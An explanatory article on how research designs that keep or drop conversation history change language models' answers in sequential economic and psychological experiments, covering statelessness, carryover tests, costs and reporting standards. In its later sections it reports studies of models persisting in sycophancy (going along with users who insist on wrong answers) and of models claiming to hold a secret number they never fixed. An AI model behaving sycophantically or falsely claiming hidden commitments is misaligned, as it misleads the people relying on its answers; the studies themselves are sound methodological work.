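# Full conversation history or independent queries: how the format changes language models' choices in sequential decision tasks

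## What does a language model know about earlier rounds?

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers in economics, psychology and computer science now test them with experiments originally designed for people, such as dividing money, choosing between lotteries or playing a repeated game. Most of these tasks consist of several decisions in a row, each called a *round*. A *run* is one pass through all the rounds, which the researcher treats as one simulated subject.

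In round 20 of a task, a language model has access to the first 19 rounds only if the researcher includes them in its input. A human subject remembers earlier rounds, and the researcher can do little to prevent this. With a model, the researcher can keep every round in one conversation or ask each question in a new one, and the model's answers can differ between the two formats.

### How a script calls a chat model

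The experimenter's script sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API). Each request is a list of messages, and each message has a role. The system message holds standing instructions, such as the rules of the experiment. User messages hold what the person or script writes, and assistant messages hold what the model wrote. The model reads the whole list as one text and generates the next assistant message.

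A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a request and its reply can contain together. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* gives a limit of up to one million tokens for its Claude models, depending on the model.

The model keeps nothing after it replies. OpenAI's documentation page *Conversation state* calls each request "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, the script adds the model's reply and the next user message to the list, then sends the whole list again. The script can instead send a reference to the previous response, and OpenAI's servers then fetch the earlier text. This changes little, since OpenAI still bills every earlier token in the chain as input. In *Position*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) make the general point that added context carries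 text forward from earlier exchanges while the underlying model stays stateless.

The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one at random, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a reply could begin with 60 (probability 0.6) or 50 (probability 0.4). Temperature 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged, 0.5 changes them to about 0.69 and 0.31, and 0.1 raises the probability of 60 to about 0.98. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token.

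Many older experiments fix the temperature, but researchers can no longer do this on some current models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells programmers to remove the temperature setting from any request in which the model reasons before answering, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason first. Identical requests can therefore get different answers, so comparing a single answer from each design cannot show whether the design affects the model's choices.

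### The same three rounds in four designs

In a small example task, the system turn reads: "Divide 100 points between account A and account B. A coin toss then picks the account that pays. Reply with two numbers, A first." Each round has new payout rates, and the model answers, say, "60, 40" in round 1 and "45, 55" in round 2. The table shows everything the model receives after the system turn.

| Design | Request | What the model reads after the rules |
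|---|---|---|
| Cumulative chat history | First | A user turn with "A pays 2 cents a point, B pays 1." |
| | Second | The same user turn, an assistant turn with "60, 40", and a user turn with "A pays 1 cent a point, B pays 2." |
| | Third | All of the above, an assistant turn with "45, 55", and a user turn with "A pays 1 cent a point, B pays 1." |
| Independent query | First | A user turn with "A pays 2 cents a point, B pays 1." |
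| | Second | A user turn with "A pays 1 cent a point, B pays 2." |
| | Third | A user turn with "A pays 1 cent a point, B pays 1." |
| Batch prompt | Only one | A user turn with "Round 1: A pays 2 cents a point, B pays 1. Round 2: A pays 1 cent a point, B pays 2. Round 3: A pays 1 cent a point, B pays 1. Answer all three." |
| Written history | First | A user turn with "A pays 2 cents a point, B pays 1." |
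| | Second | A user turn with "Record: in round 1 A paid 2 cents a point, B paid 1, and you chose 60, 40. New round: A pays 1 cent a point, B pays 2." |
| | Third | A user turn with "Record: in round 1 A paid 2 cents a point, B paid 1, and you chose 60, 40. In round 2 A paid 1 cent a point, B paid 2, and you chose 45, 55. New round: A pays 1 cent a point, B pays 1." |

In round 1, the model receives the same text in the cumulative, independent and written designs, so any difference in its choices between designs is sampling noise. The texts first differ in round 2.

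With independent queries, the model answers each round without seeing its answers to the others. A researcher can group three of these answers as one simulated subject's run, but the grouping is arbitrary, because any round 1 answer could be paired with any round 2 answer. The design does provide a *baseline answer* for each question, which is the answer, or the spread of answers over many repeats, that the model gives when it has seen nothing else.

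The batch prompt, which some papers call single-turn dialogue, is closer to a conversation than to an independent query. The model generates its reply token by token, so its round 1 answer, "60, 40", is already in its context when it answers round 2. It also reads the round 3 question before it answers round 1.

Written history and cumulative chat history can contain the same facts but differ in who appears to have stated them. An earlier answer such as "60, 40" appears in the assistant's own turn in the chat, while in a written history the user reports it. The researcher can also shorten, reorder or reword a written history. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "harness" for the code around a model, which includes prompt construction and state management. Because this code determines how the model receives the history, it is part of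 the treatment in an experiment.

A long chat may also stop including every earlier round in full. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces such as claude.ai can manage the context window on a "first in, first out" basis, dropping the oldest rounds first. It also offers programmers a service that replaces early turns with a summary. A run of several hundred rounds can therefore begin as cumulative chat history and end as something closer to written history.

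### Choices, outcomes and reasons

The histories in the table contain only questions and the model's own choices, but a history can also include outcomes and the model's stated reasons. If the coin picks account B in round 1, the division 60, 40 earns 40 cents, whereas account A would have earned 120. The script can add this result at the start of the next user turn. Information about what a choice led to is called *feedback*. If the prompt asks for an explanation, the model might write "A pays double, so I put more there", and in a cumulative chat that sentence stays in the history for every later round.

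The earlier choice, its payoff and the stated reason can each affect the model's next choice differently. A model given only "60, 40" can copy the numbers. If the history also includes the 40-cent payoff, the model can react to bad luck by shifting points to B. If it includes the stated reason, the model can apply the rule in that reason, which means reversing the numbers in round 2, where B pays double. When a script sends all three and the model chooses 40, 60 in round 2, the researcher cannot tell from that run whether the model followed the rule or reacted to the disappointing payoff.

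### Could the model carry something that is not in the text?

People can settle on a plan in round 1 and remember it without stating it. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can do anything similar. They prompted each model to think of an integer between 1 and 10 without revealing it, then inserted a fixed reply in the model's turn acknowledging that it had. They then asked whether it was a specific number, using separate trials for each number from 1 to 10. They ran each query 200 times on each of 17 models.

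A short calculation gives the test. Suppose an honest player fixes a number before hearing the question. If the number is 4, the player answers "yes" to the question about 4 and "no" to the other nine, so across the ten questions there is exactly one "yes". That holds for every number the player might have picked, and therefore also on average, however strongly the player favours some numbers:

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1.

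Seven of the 17 models had a sum of exactly zero, meaning they claimed to have a number in mind but then denied that it was any of the ten. Most of the others also fell far short of one, including DeepSeek-R1 at 0.64 and o3-Mini at 0.205. Three models came close to one: the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 1.085, the smallest LLaMA 3.1 model at 0.98 and the largest at 1.195.

If the model has fixed a number, the sum must be near one, but a sum near one does not prove that it has. Huang and colleagues therefore changed the range for the GPT-4o version. The sum rose to 2.18 with numbers from 1 to 3 and fell to 0.08 with numbers from 1 to 20, so the good result with numbers from 1 to 10 was a coincidence. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 did not help either. It raised the share of "yes" answers to the number 7 from 0.605 to 0.895, so the model favoured 7 more strongly but still had not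 fixed a number beforehand.

The same team's second experiment is harder to interpret. The model has to pick an object in secret and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others in weight, length and so on. GPT-4o first contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average, and only 13.5% of 200 trials reached the end without a contradiction. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model having no hidden object. But when they both named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, the share of trials without a contradiction rose only to 27.5%, so much of the failure must come from errors in comparing objects.

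*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model cannot hold to a secret word if it reads only the public conversation. Suppose two secret words both fit the conversation so far, but the next guess requires a different reply for each. The model receives the same input in both cases, so its reply probabilities are the same and it cannot be right for both words. It can still play consistently by working out from the transcript which replies remain possible and choosing among them, but then its replies determine the secret word as the game goes on.

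Servers store intermediate calculations for text a language model has already processed, which saves work when the same text comes back. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) examines whether these calculations could preserve a number the model never wrote down. They cannot contain such a number, because they depend only on the tokens and the model's fixed weights. In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls-and-Cows against ChatGPT's voice mode, in which ChatGPT had to keep a five-digit number secret. It contradicted itself in all five games, by the seventh turn at the latest. In one game, its first six replies left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the researchers guessed 73685, ChatGPT scored the guess as two digits right.

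In a decision task, a model therefore starts round 3 without any private plan it made in round 1, unless some part of the system saved that plan.

### Hidden reasoning and product memory

Reasoning models generate reasoning before the visible answer, and the user does not normally see it. Whether this reasoning is kept for the next turn depends on the model and the settings. According to OpenAI, models released before GPT-5.6 drop the reasoning from earlier turns by default, while GPT-5.6 models keep it. Models that support both modes have a setting to switch between them, and each response shows which mode applied. Anthropic's API keeps earlier thinking by default on Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and their successors, and strips it on older Opus and Sonnet models. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the newest models, including the small Claude Haiku 5.5, can use earlier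 thinking if the script sends it back. A script that copies only the visible answers into the next request loses the earlier reasoning on any of these models.

Keeping a model's earlier reasoning in the conversation can make its later answers much more consistent. Baldelli and colleagues had four open-weight models host Hangman for four turns, in 50 games per condition. They then split each conversation into branches. In one, they asked the model for its secret word, and in the others they asked about candidate words that fitted the game so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. Pass rates ranged from 2% to 12% when earlier reasoning was discarded and from 82% to 98% when all of it was kept. But in a second task, where the model played a patient with a secret illness, one of the four models passed only 16% of the time even with all its reasoning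 kept.

Two studies that both report "full conversation history" may therefore have shown their models different things. Editing the history can also affect what the model sees. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI's system responds to inserted or changed text by removing the reasoning that came after the edit. On Anthropic's newest models, the same edit either produces an error or drops the reasoning, depending on a setting. A *forced history*, in which the experimenter writes an earlier answer into the model's turn, will usually lack the reasoning that would have accompanied an answer the model produced itself.

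In consumer apps, a new chat can still draw on earlier ones. ChatGPT's memory feature stores facts about the user and insights from past chats to personalise later ones. Kocakir and Ugurdag opened a new chat for each game but left memory on, and they acknowledge that later games could in principle have drawn on earlier ones. A new chat in an app is an independent query only when such features are off. Through the API, researchers directly control whether the model sees earlier rounds, as long as their script does not attach a new request to an old conversation.

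### Carryover and path dependence

*Carryover* is a change in a later answer caused by an earlier question, answer or outcome in the context. It probably occurred in one of the Bulls-and-Cows games, where ChatGPT gave five different guesses the same score from turn 2 to turn 6, with one digit in the right place and three in the wrong place. Some secret number could still have produced the first four of these scores, but none could have produced the fifth as well. Kocakir and Ugurdag suspect that ChatGPT was repeating a recent answer instead of scoring the guess.

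*Path dependence* is carryover that makes a whole run depend on what happened early in it. For example, suppose the points task asks the same question in every round, and a model's baseline answer is "60, 40" half the time and "50, 50" the other half. In a cumulative chat, the model repeats its previous answer with probability c and otherwise draws a new one from the baseline. Starting with "60, 40" rather than "50, 50" then raises the chance of "60, 40" in round n by c to the power n − 1. If c is 0.5, this difference shrinks to 0.002 by round 10, so each answer affects the next but the first has almost no effect on the tenth. If c is 0.99, the difference is still 0.91 in round 10, and a hundred runs of ten rounds contain little more information than a hundred first answers.

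## Why keep the conversation going, and why start afresh each time?

Independent queries and cumulative chat history measure different things. If a researcher studies how a model divides 100 points when account A pays twice as much as account B, independent queries show how it answers when asked only this question, while cumulative history shows how it answers in round 12, after eleven similar decisions. The right design depends on what the researcher wants to claim about the model. Researchers also consider similarity to human experiments, statistical convenience and cost, which do not all favour the same design.

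### The case for one conversation

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, recommend asking a simulated subject several questions in turn and keeping the earlier exchanges in the model's context, so that its experience is much like that of a human subject who answers a series of questions in one sitting. They want procedures for models to match those for people as closely as possible, which makes the results easier to compare. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how winning or losing money would feel. They liken the condition in which a model sees its previous ratings to human tasks in which people rate one outcome after another.

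Keeping the history also lets a model learn during a run. The model has no other memory of earlier rounds, so a researcher who wants to know whether it becomes more cautious after a loss, or learns by trial and error which of two options gives the higher reward, has to show it what happened in those rounds.

Some games require feedback. Mei and colleagues (2024) asked each simulated subject several questions, with feedback between them, to draw out its strategy. Wang and colleagues point out that a batch prompt cannot do this, because the experimenter cannot report the result of a choice the model has not yet made. A written history could also provide this feedback, so the need for feedback is a reason to show the model what has already happened, but not a reason to use a chat in particular.

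Short games can avoid the problem. In *Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation* (2023), Bauer, Liebich and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before responding. Each player earns 30 if both cooperate and 10 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the other player earns 5. The study used the *strategy method*, in which players say in advance what they would do in every situation that could arise, so the game doesn't have to be played out. This game needs only three answers: the first move, the response to cooperation and the response to defection.

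A repeated game has too many possible histories to query a model about each one. If two players choose simultaneously between cooperating and defecting, each round has four possible outcomes, so by round 10 there are 4⁹, or 262,144, possible histories. The only practical option is to play the game and follow the one history that results.

### The case for separate conversations

If each question has its own conversation, no answer can affect another. In *Money Illusion in Large Language Models*, Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione (2025) tested six models for money illusion, the tendency to judge sums of money by their face value rather than by what they will buy. They gave the models twelve scenarios from a well-known human study, ten times each, and opened a separate chat session for each scenario to keep the answers independent.

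One of their problems shows how a shared conversation could have distorted the answers. Ann gets a 2% raise in a year without inflation, and Barbara gets a 5% raise in a year with 4% inflation. Asked who was doing better in economic terms, the model correctly named Ann in 98% of 60 answers. Asked who was happier, it named Barbara in 53%. In a single chat, the second question would have followed the model's own answer in favour of Ann. Ciganovic and colleagues did not need to test whether this would have changed the 53%, because they asked the questions in separate sessions.

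Separate conversations also spare the researcher from choosing an order for the scenarios. Twelve scenarios in one chat can come in about 479 million orders, and the researcher has to pick one or randomise.

The design also matters when a study draws conclusions about advice. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to divide points in 25 rounds and measured how consistent the choices were. They took the high consistency as evidence that GPT could serve as a general decision-support tool. But a person who asks such a tool for one allocation usually starts a new conversation and gets the model's baseline answer. If 25 answers are consistent because the model could see its earlier ones, they are weak evidence that 25 separate customers would get compatible advice.

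An AI agent that manages one person's money over many weeks is a different case. Marks and Vollberg mention that the trading platform Robinhood lets customers authorise AI agents to trade through dedicated accounts. If such an agent works with a record of its past trades, a test without history would leave out something that affects its behaviour.

Starting afresh also simplifies the statistics, because repeated independent queries to the same model with the same settings are independent draws from one distribution, and standard tests apply to them directly. Answers within a cumulative run are not independent draws, so treating them as such will overstate the precision of the results.

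Independent responses from a language model are still not the same as responses from independent people. According to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), it is unclear what identity or identities a language model embodies, and the variation between its responses may be variation within a single subject. If so, a hundred responses would show how much one subject's answers vary, but little about how people differ. Keeping the chat history does not solve this, since a hundred runs could also be one subject taking the same test a hundred times.

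### Designs in between

Researchers can also keep the history but control its contents. *Pay What LLM Wants* (2025) gave models the profiles of real Korean participants in an economics experiment and asked the models to answer as those people would, with the questions in the original order. In one condition, the conversation log contained each participant's actual answers instead of the model's earlier guesses, so an early mistake could not affect later predictions. This kind of forced history is possible only where human data already exist.

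Marks and Vollberg had models both rate outcomes and choose between gambles. In the first of their two studies, the written history included both the ratings and the choices. In the second, a stock-trading task, they left out the choices so that a model could not base its next gamble on its previous ones, for example by settling into a habit over many similar trials. They kept the ratings because they wanted to know whether a model's stated feelings would affect its choices.

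### Tokens, money and length

Cumulative chat history costs more because every request repeats all the earlier ones. Suppose the rules take 500 tokens, each question 80 and each answer 20. The request in round k then contains 500 tokens of rules, k questions and k − 1 answers. Over n rounds the input adds up to

500n + 80 × n(n + 1)/2 + 20 × n(n − 1)/2.

The last two terms grow with the square of the number of rounds. Independent queries need only 580n tokens in total, and a batch prompt needs 500 + 80n. The table shows the input cost of 100 runs, before any discount for repeated text, at $2.50 per million tokens, the price Wang and colleagues quote for GPT-4o.

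| Design | Input tokens per run, 25 rounds | Cost of 100 runs | Input tokens per run, 250 rounds | Cost of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative chat history | 44,500 | $11 | 3,257,500 | $814 |
| Independent query | 14,500 | $4 | 145,000 | $36 |
| Batch prompt | 2,500 | $0.63 | 20,500 | $5 |

Cost is a poor reason to choose one design over the other for a typical experiment of 25 short rounds. Marks and Vollberg spent about $70 on all the data for their two studies, which covered ten models. Cost matters more with hundreds of rounds, long instructions or models that write long reasoning. Time can matter too, because a script can send thousands of independent queries at once, while each round of a cumulative run must wait for the previous one.

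Context length used to be a hard limit. GPT-3.5 could typically take in about 4,096 tokens, so the example task would have exceeded the limit after round 35. The million-token windows of some current models remove that limit for most experiments, but a long context can still affect the answers. Wang and colleagues warn that a model may overlook important information from early in a long text. If a model's choices drift over 200 rounds, the cause could be the content of the earlier rounds or the amount of text.

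Researchers sometimes shorten the task to keep the history manageable, so the designs then differ in length as well as format. In their first study, Marks and Vollberg collected 80 ratings and 90 choices per simulated participant with independent queries, but only 40 and 45 when the model saw its history. They also ran the history and batch conditions on two of their ten models.

### How experimenters handle the same problem with people

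In experiments with people, a *within-subject* design has each person make all the decisions, while a *between-subject* design gives different people different decisions. Keeping the full chat history resembles a within-subject design. Independent queries resemble a between-subject design, except that the same model answers every time, so each question requires only a new request rather than a new participant.

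In within-subject economics experiments that pay for every decision, a person who has already taken nine gambles may play the tenth safe to balance the total. The usual remedy, as Wilcox (2024) explains in *Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment*, is to pay for only one problem. After the subject has made all the choices, a random device selects one, and the subject plays it for real money.

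The reasoning behind this rule takes one line of algebra. With J problems, each has a 1/J chance of being the one that pays. If U(c) is the value the subject places on a choice c, the expected value of the whole set is

(1/J) × [U(c₁) + U(c₂) + … + U(c_J)].

The choice in problem 7 affects only the seventh term, so the best answer to problem 7 is the same whatever the subject does in the others. This holds for anyone who maximises expected utility, and also for people who look at each problem on its own, which psychologists call the isolation effect. Either way, the probability of choosing a given lottery should be the same whether the experiment has a hundred problems or only that one. For a language model, the equivalent claim is that its answer in round 12 of a run has the same distribution as its baseline answer.

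The evidence that people treat each problem in isolation is mixed but fairly favourable. In Wilcox's account, Brown and Healy (2018) found no significant violation of isolation when each problem appeared on its own screen and one problem, chosen at random, was paid. Harrison and Swarthout (2014) and Cox and colleagues (2015) did find violations under those conditions, but their tests depend on assumptions about how people value risk. Brown and Healy attribute most such findings to how the experiments presented the problems. Baltussen and colleagues (2012) showed that isolation can fail when each trial is a game with several stages.

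These studies compare how often people choose an option with and without other problems around it. Wilcox tested whether a choice depends on the one just before it, which is closer to carryover. Each of 204 people made 100 choices between a riskier and a safer lottery, in two blocks of 50. Twelve target problems appeared in both blocks. The problem just before each target made the risky lottery attractive in one block and the safe lottery attractive in the other, so most people faced the same target once after choosing a risky lottery and once after choosing a safe one.

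Wilcox scored a target +1 if the person took the risky lottery only after a risky choice, −1 if only after a safe choice, and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.0069 (standard error 0.0084), which is indistinguishable from zero. The 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.02, so any dependence on the previous choice was small. The test used simple lotteries with no feedback until the end, and it could not detect the influence of choices before the previous one. Wilcox does not extend the result to repeated games or markets.

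A cumulative chat reproduces the procedure of a human experiment, but it doesn't necessarily make a model behave more like the participants. If people in that experiment treat each lottery almost independently, a model that keeps repeating "60, 40" because those numbers appear earlier in the chat behaves less like them than it would with independent queries. In other tasks, people are sensitive to context. Marks and Vollberg point to human studies in which preferences reverse depending on whether people judge options separately or side by side. How human a design is therefore depends on the task, and researchers have to compare behaviour as well as procedure.

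Wang and colleagues told their models that one randomly selected round would count for payment, as in a human experiment. With people, this rule removes a financial reason to connect the rounds. But a model receives no money, and any carryover comes from the earlier text, which remains in the conversation even when the prompt includes the rule. Wang and colleagues also found that removing the hypothetical payment made no substantial difference to how consistent their four models' choices were.

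### What published studies did

Wang and colleagues reviewed 12 experiments on language models from leading journals and conferences. In eight, each simulated subject answered only one question, so the queries were independent whether or not the researchers had deliberately chosen that format. In the other four, each simulated subject answered several questions. The review's table lists three of these as multi-turn (Binz and Schulz, 2023; Webb and colleagues, 2023; Mei and colleagues, 2024) and the study by Chen and colleagues as single-turn, but the review's text counts only two as multi-turn.

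Wang and colleagues recommend multi-turn dialogue only over the batch prompt, and their main evidence is that the batch prompt made the choices of two small models less consistent. They used both cumulative chat history and independent queries but did not compare them. Their first study kept 25 rounds in one conversation. In their second, on games such as dividing money with a stranger, partly to avoid learning effects, they collected only first-round decisions, which are independent queries.

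The label "single-turn" is also ambiguous. In the original experiment, Chen and colleagues began with a system message announcing 25 rounds of decisions. They described the task in an assistant message, as though the model had written it, and then repeated the decision text 25 times with different payout rates. To reduce variation and make the results easier to replicate, they sent the questions "continuously, without interruption". That could mean one message with 25 questions, 25 user messages in one request, or 25 requests in quick succession. They do not say whether the model's answers appeared between the questions.

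The difference matters because the model could read all 25 payout rates before its first answer in only the first two cases. Two members of the original team, Liu and Zhong, also worked on the later review, so the team probably did send all the questions in one request, as the review's classification indicates. If so, this was in effect a batch prompt, and the 25 answers were not independent, even though the study involved no back-and-forth conversation.

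Bauer and colleagues deliberately put five questions in one batch prompt: the three decisions in the prisoner's dilemma, and two estimates of how likely a human second mover was to cooperate. They sent this prompt to each model 200 times and correctly counted each reply as one independent observation containing five answers.

They needed the five answers together to test whether a model's first move made sense given its expectations and its own behaviour as second mover. A theory in which players care about their own payoffs, total payoffs and fairness could account for 84.5% of GPT-3.5's replies and 97% of GPT-4's, compared with 79.2% of people. Independent queries could not have produced this comparison, because nothing would link a particular first move to a particular expectation. But the model wrote its later answers with the earlier ones in its context, so some of the agreement may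 come from fitting later answers to earlier ones. The same could be true of the human participants, who also gave all their answers in one task.

### What researchers now have to report

Readers can interpret such results only if the paper makes clear what the model saw. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues set a minimum standard for this in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (July 2026). They had 68 experts rate a draft list of items, revised it and put it to a vote of 80 experts. Fourteen items won the required support of more than two-thirds. The checklist, called GUIDE-LLM, does not specify which design to use.

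Two items in *GUIDE-LLM* concern conversation history. In item B.2, researchers state whether they used the model in "chat mode" (an ongoing conversation) or in stateless mode (separate prompts). In item B.5, they state whether the model had memory across conversations, since such memory can let other chats influence the output. Ciganovic and colleagues used free online chatbots with default settings and do not say whether any memory feature was on, so this concern applies to their study.

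The two categories in item B.2 do not cover every design. In the completed checklist included with their paper, Marks and Vollberg describe every call as stateless and tick "No" for persistent memory. Both answers are correct, because each request contained one system message and one user message, and the provider stored nothing between requests. But in one condition, the user message contained the model's own previous trials. They explain this in the free text beside each answer, but a reader who looked only at the categories would think the whole study used independent queries.

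Printed prompts do not always show what the model received in each request. Chen and colleagues give the wording of every message in their appendix but do not make clear how they combined the messages into requests. Full transcripts would answer that, but Feuerriegel and colleagues list them only among the optional items, which fell short of two-thirds support. Marks and Vollberg went beyond the minimum and deposited the user prompt and raw response for each usable trial in their single-question and history conditions, so other researchers can check which earlier answers the model was shown.

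## How can one tell that an earlier answer changed a later one?

Suppose a model favours account A in rounds 4 and 5 of a cumulative chat. The first answer may have influenced the second, or the two questions may have been alike. If A pays double in both rounds, the model will probably favour A both times even when each question is an independent query.

Similar questions can produce a strong correlation between neighbouring answers without any carryover. Suppose half of all quizzes contain only hard questions, which a model gets wrong 80% of the time, and the other half contain only easy ones, which it gets wrong 20% of the time. The model answers every question separately. It gets 50% of questions wrong overall, but 68% wrong after a wrong answer and 32% wrong after a right one, because a wrong answer usually means the quiz is hard (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68).

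### Conversations as a two-state chain

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly hallucination, refusal of requests and sycophancy persist within a conversation. Hallucination here means any wrong answer to a factual question, and sycophancy means going along with a user who insists on a wrong answer or doubts a right one. They tested three open-weight models on two datasets for each behaviour, with 100 conversations of 20 turns for each combination of model and dataset.

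They marked each answer as showing the behaviour or not, and counted how often each kind of answer followed the other. This treats the conversation as a *Markov chain*, a process in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The result is a *transition matrix*. The one for SORRY-Bench, a dataset of requests that a model should refuse, looks like this when averaged over the three models:

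| Previous answer | Next answer refuses | Next answer complies |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Complied | 0.33 | 0.67 |

If the previous answer made no difference to the probabilities, the two rows would be identical. The diagonal from top left to bottom right would then contain p and 1 − p, so its sum, called the *trace*, would be 1. A trace above 1 means that answers tend to repeat, and a trace below 1 means that they tend to alternate. Here the trace is 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. Subtracting 1 gives 0.57, which is the chance of a refusal after a refusal minus the chance of a refusal after a compliant answer.

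The mean trace over the six datasets was 1.31. The two refusal datasets had the highest traces, at 1.57 and 1.59, and the two hallucination datasets had the lowest, at 1.13 and 1.12. The sycophancy datasets had traces of 1.33 and 1.14. Simhi and colleagues also tested two closed models on the hallucination and sycophancy datasets. Traces ranged from 1.02 to 1.23 for GPT-5 and from 0.99 to 1.40 for Claude Opus 4.5.

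Simhi and colleagues interpret these values as carryover. But to imitate a conversation on one topic, they followed each question with the most similar unused one. The quiz example has a trace of 0.68 + 0.68 = 1.36 without any carryover, so a mean of 1.31 could come entirely from the choice of questions. This explanation is especially plausible for refusal, because a model that refuses one request about weapons will probably refuse the next one even in a fresh conversation.

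### Comparing with the baseline answer

One remedy is to ask the same questions in the same order as independent queries and compute the trace again. In the quiz example, both designs would give 1.36, and the zero difference would correctly show that the history had no effect. *B-score* (2025) makes a similar comparison with a single question, asked 30 times in separate conversations and 30 times in a row in one conversation. Because the question never changes, differences between questions cannot explain why the two sets of answers differ, if they do.

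This comparison measures the effect of the whole history, including the earlier questions and the added length. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, isolated the effect of the earlier answer by hiding it. They asked the model Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then showed it the same exchange again with advice from a fictitious second model and let it change its answer. The first answer was visible in some conditions and replaced with "xx" in others.

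The model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. In conditions that replaced the advice with "xx", the model never changed a visible answer. The condition with both answer and advice hidden is the baseline, because any change there comes from random sampling or small differences in the prompt.

Even small differences between prompts can change a model's answers. In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, it changed 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable share. A researcher who tested only the gender swap might have concluded that the model was especially sensitive to gender. For the same reason, a study of how earlier answers affect later ones needs a control history, such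 as one with the answers blanked out or with irrelevant text of similar length.

### Changing the order

Shuffling the questions removes the connection between neighbouring ones. When Simhi and colleagues did this, the mean trace fell from 1.31 to 1.06. The trace was 1.00 and 1.01 on the hallucination datasets, so a wrong answer no longer predicted another one. It fell to 1.09 and 1.04 for refusal, and to 1.12 and 1.06 for sycophancy.

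They conclude that carryover depends on a coherent topic. That may be right, but the same drop would occur if the original persistence came from the similarity of the questions, without any carryover. Shuffling removes both that similarity and any influence that operates only between related questions, so it cannot separate the two. The remaining 0.06 is better evidence of carryover than the original 0.31, though it could understate the effect in a conversation that stays on one topic.

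Simhi and colleagues also measured the angle between a model's average internal state at the start of answers that showed a behaviour and its average state at the start of answers that did not. In the original conversations, larger angles went with larger traces (correlation 0.78 across models and datasets). After shuffling, the angles stayed about the same while the traces fell, so a large angle alone does not produce persistence. They acknowledge that the correlation does not strictly demonstrate causality.

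Survey researchers ask the same two questions in both orders. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, gives the example of a 1997 Gallup poll. Among respondents asked about Bill Clinton first, 50% called him honest and trustworthy, and 60% then said the same of Al Gore. Among those asked about Gore first, 68% said so of Gore and 57% of Clinton. Each politician's rating moved towards the other's when the question about him came second.

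Kang shows that a repetition model like the one in the points task can produce such shifts. If respondents repeat their first answer with probability r and otherwise answer afresh, the share of "yes" answers to the second question moves by

r × (share for the other question when asked first − share for this question when asked first).

The two first-position ratings differ by 18 points. Clinton's gain of 7 points implies an r of 0.39, and Gore's loss of 8 points implies 0.44, so a rate of about 0.4 fits both shifts fairly well. But at that rate, the model predicts that 30% of respondents would give different answers about the two politicians, and only about 22% did in the poll. This is probably because people who trusted one politician tended to trust the other anyway, which is the same problem as in the quiz, with people in place of questions. Kang also cites earlier work on 72 datasets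 that rejected a repetition model of this kind for people. An order effect alone therefore doesn't show that respondents were repeating themselves.

Kang asked a small Qwen model pairs of questions in both orders, keeping the first answer in the conversation. The answers were almost deterministic for 17 of the 18 pairs. If a model is nearly certain to say "yes" whether a question comes first or second, a modest influence from the earlier answer cannot show up in its choices. Tests for carryover therefore work best on questions where the model's baseline answers are split.

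Random question order can also affect the quantity a study is meant to measure. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) varied whether a question about nearby or faraway affordable housing came first. The order changed the estimated effect of proximity in all four models for which the paper reports this test, but not detectably in people. The study did not compare the models with people directly, so it does not establish that the models were more sensitive to order.

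### Holding the question fixed

A stricter test compares answers to the same question after different histories. Simhi and colleagues ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B. They reduced each dataset to 200 questions, so that the same question appeared in several conversations, and compared its answers based on whether the preceding answer had shown the behaviour. The two repeat probabilities they report for each dataset add up to a trace between 1.03 and 1.20, with a mean of about 1.10. One of the refusal datasets has a trace of 1.05 in this test, compared with 1.59 in the main experiment.

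The main experiment averaged three models and this check used only one, so the two means are not strictly comparable. Still, in both the shuffled and fixed-question checks, the excess over 1 was closer to 0.1 than to 0.3. Most of the persistence in the original conversations probably came from similar questions.

Even the remaining 0.1 may not be due to the earlier answer, because the earlier question varied too. A model that has just read a request for help with a crime may be warier of the next request, whether or not it refused the first. An experimenter can reduce this problem by constructing the histories deliberately. *AMEL* (2026), for example, has models judge the same item after biased or balanced histories.

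Simhi and colleagues have stronger evidence that the history as a whole affects answers. Their models always generated the most probable token, so Llama should give the same answer whenever it receives the same question as an independent query. Yet 9% to 33% of repeated questions, depending on the dataset, received mixed answers in different conversations, and 8% to 25% did when the questions were shuffled. In the two hallucination datasets, about one in ten repeated questions received mixed answers, although the average traces were 1.00 and 1.01. Earlier text can therefore change answers without making neighbouring answers more alike, and the trace does not detect that kind of carryover.

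### Varying only the earlier answer

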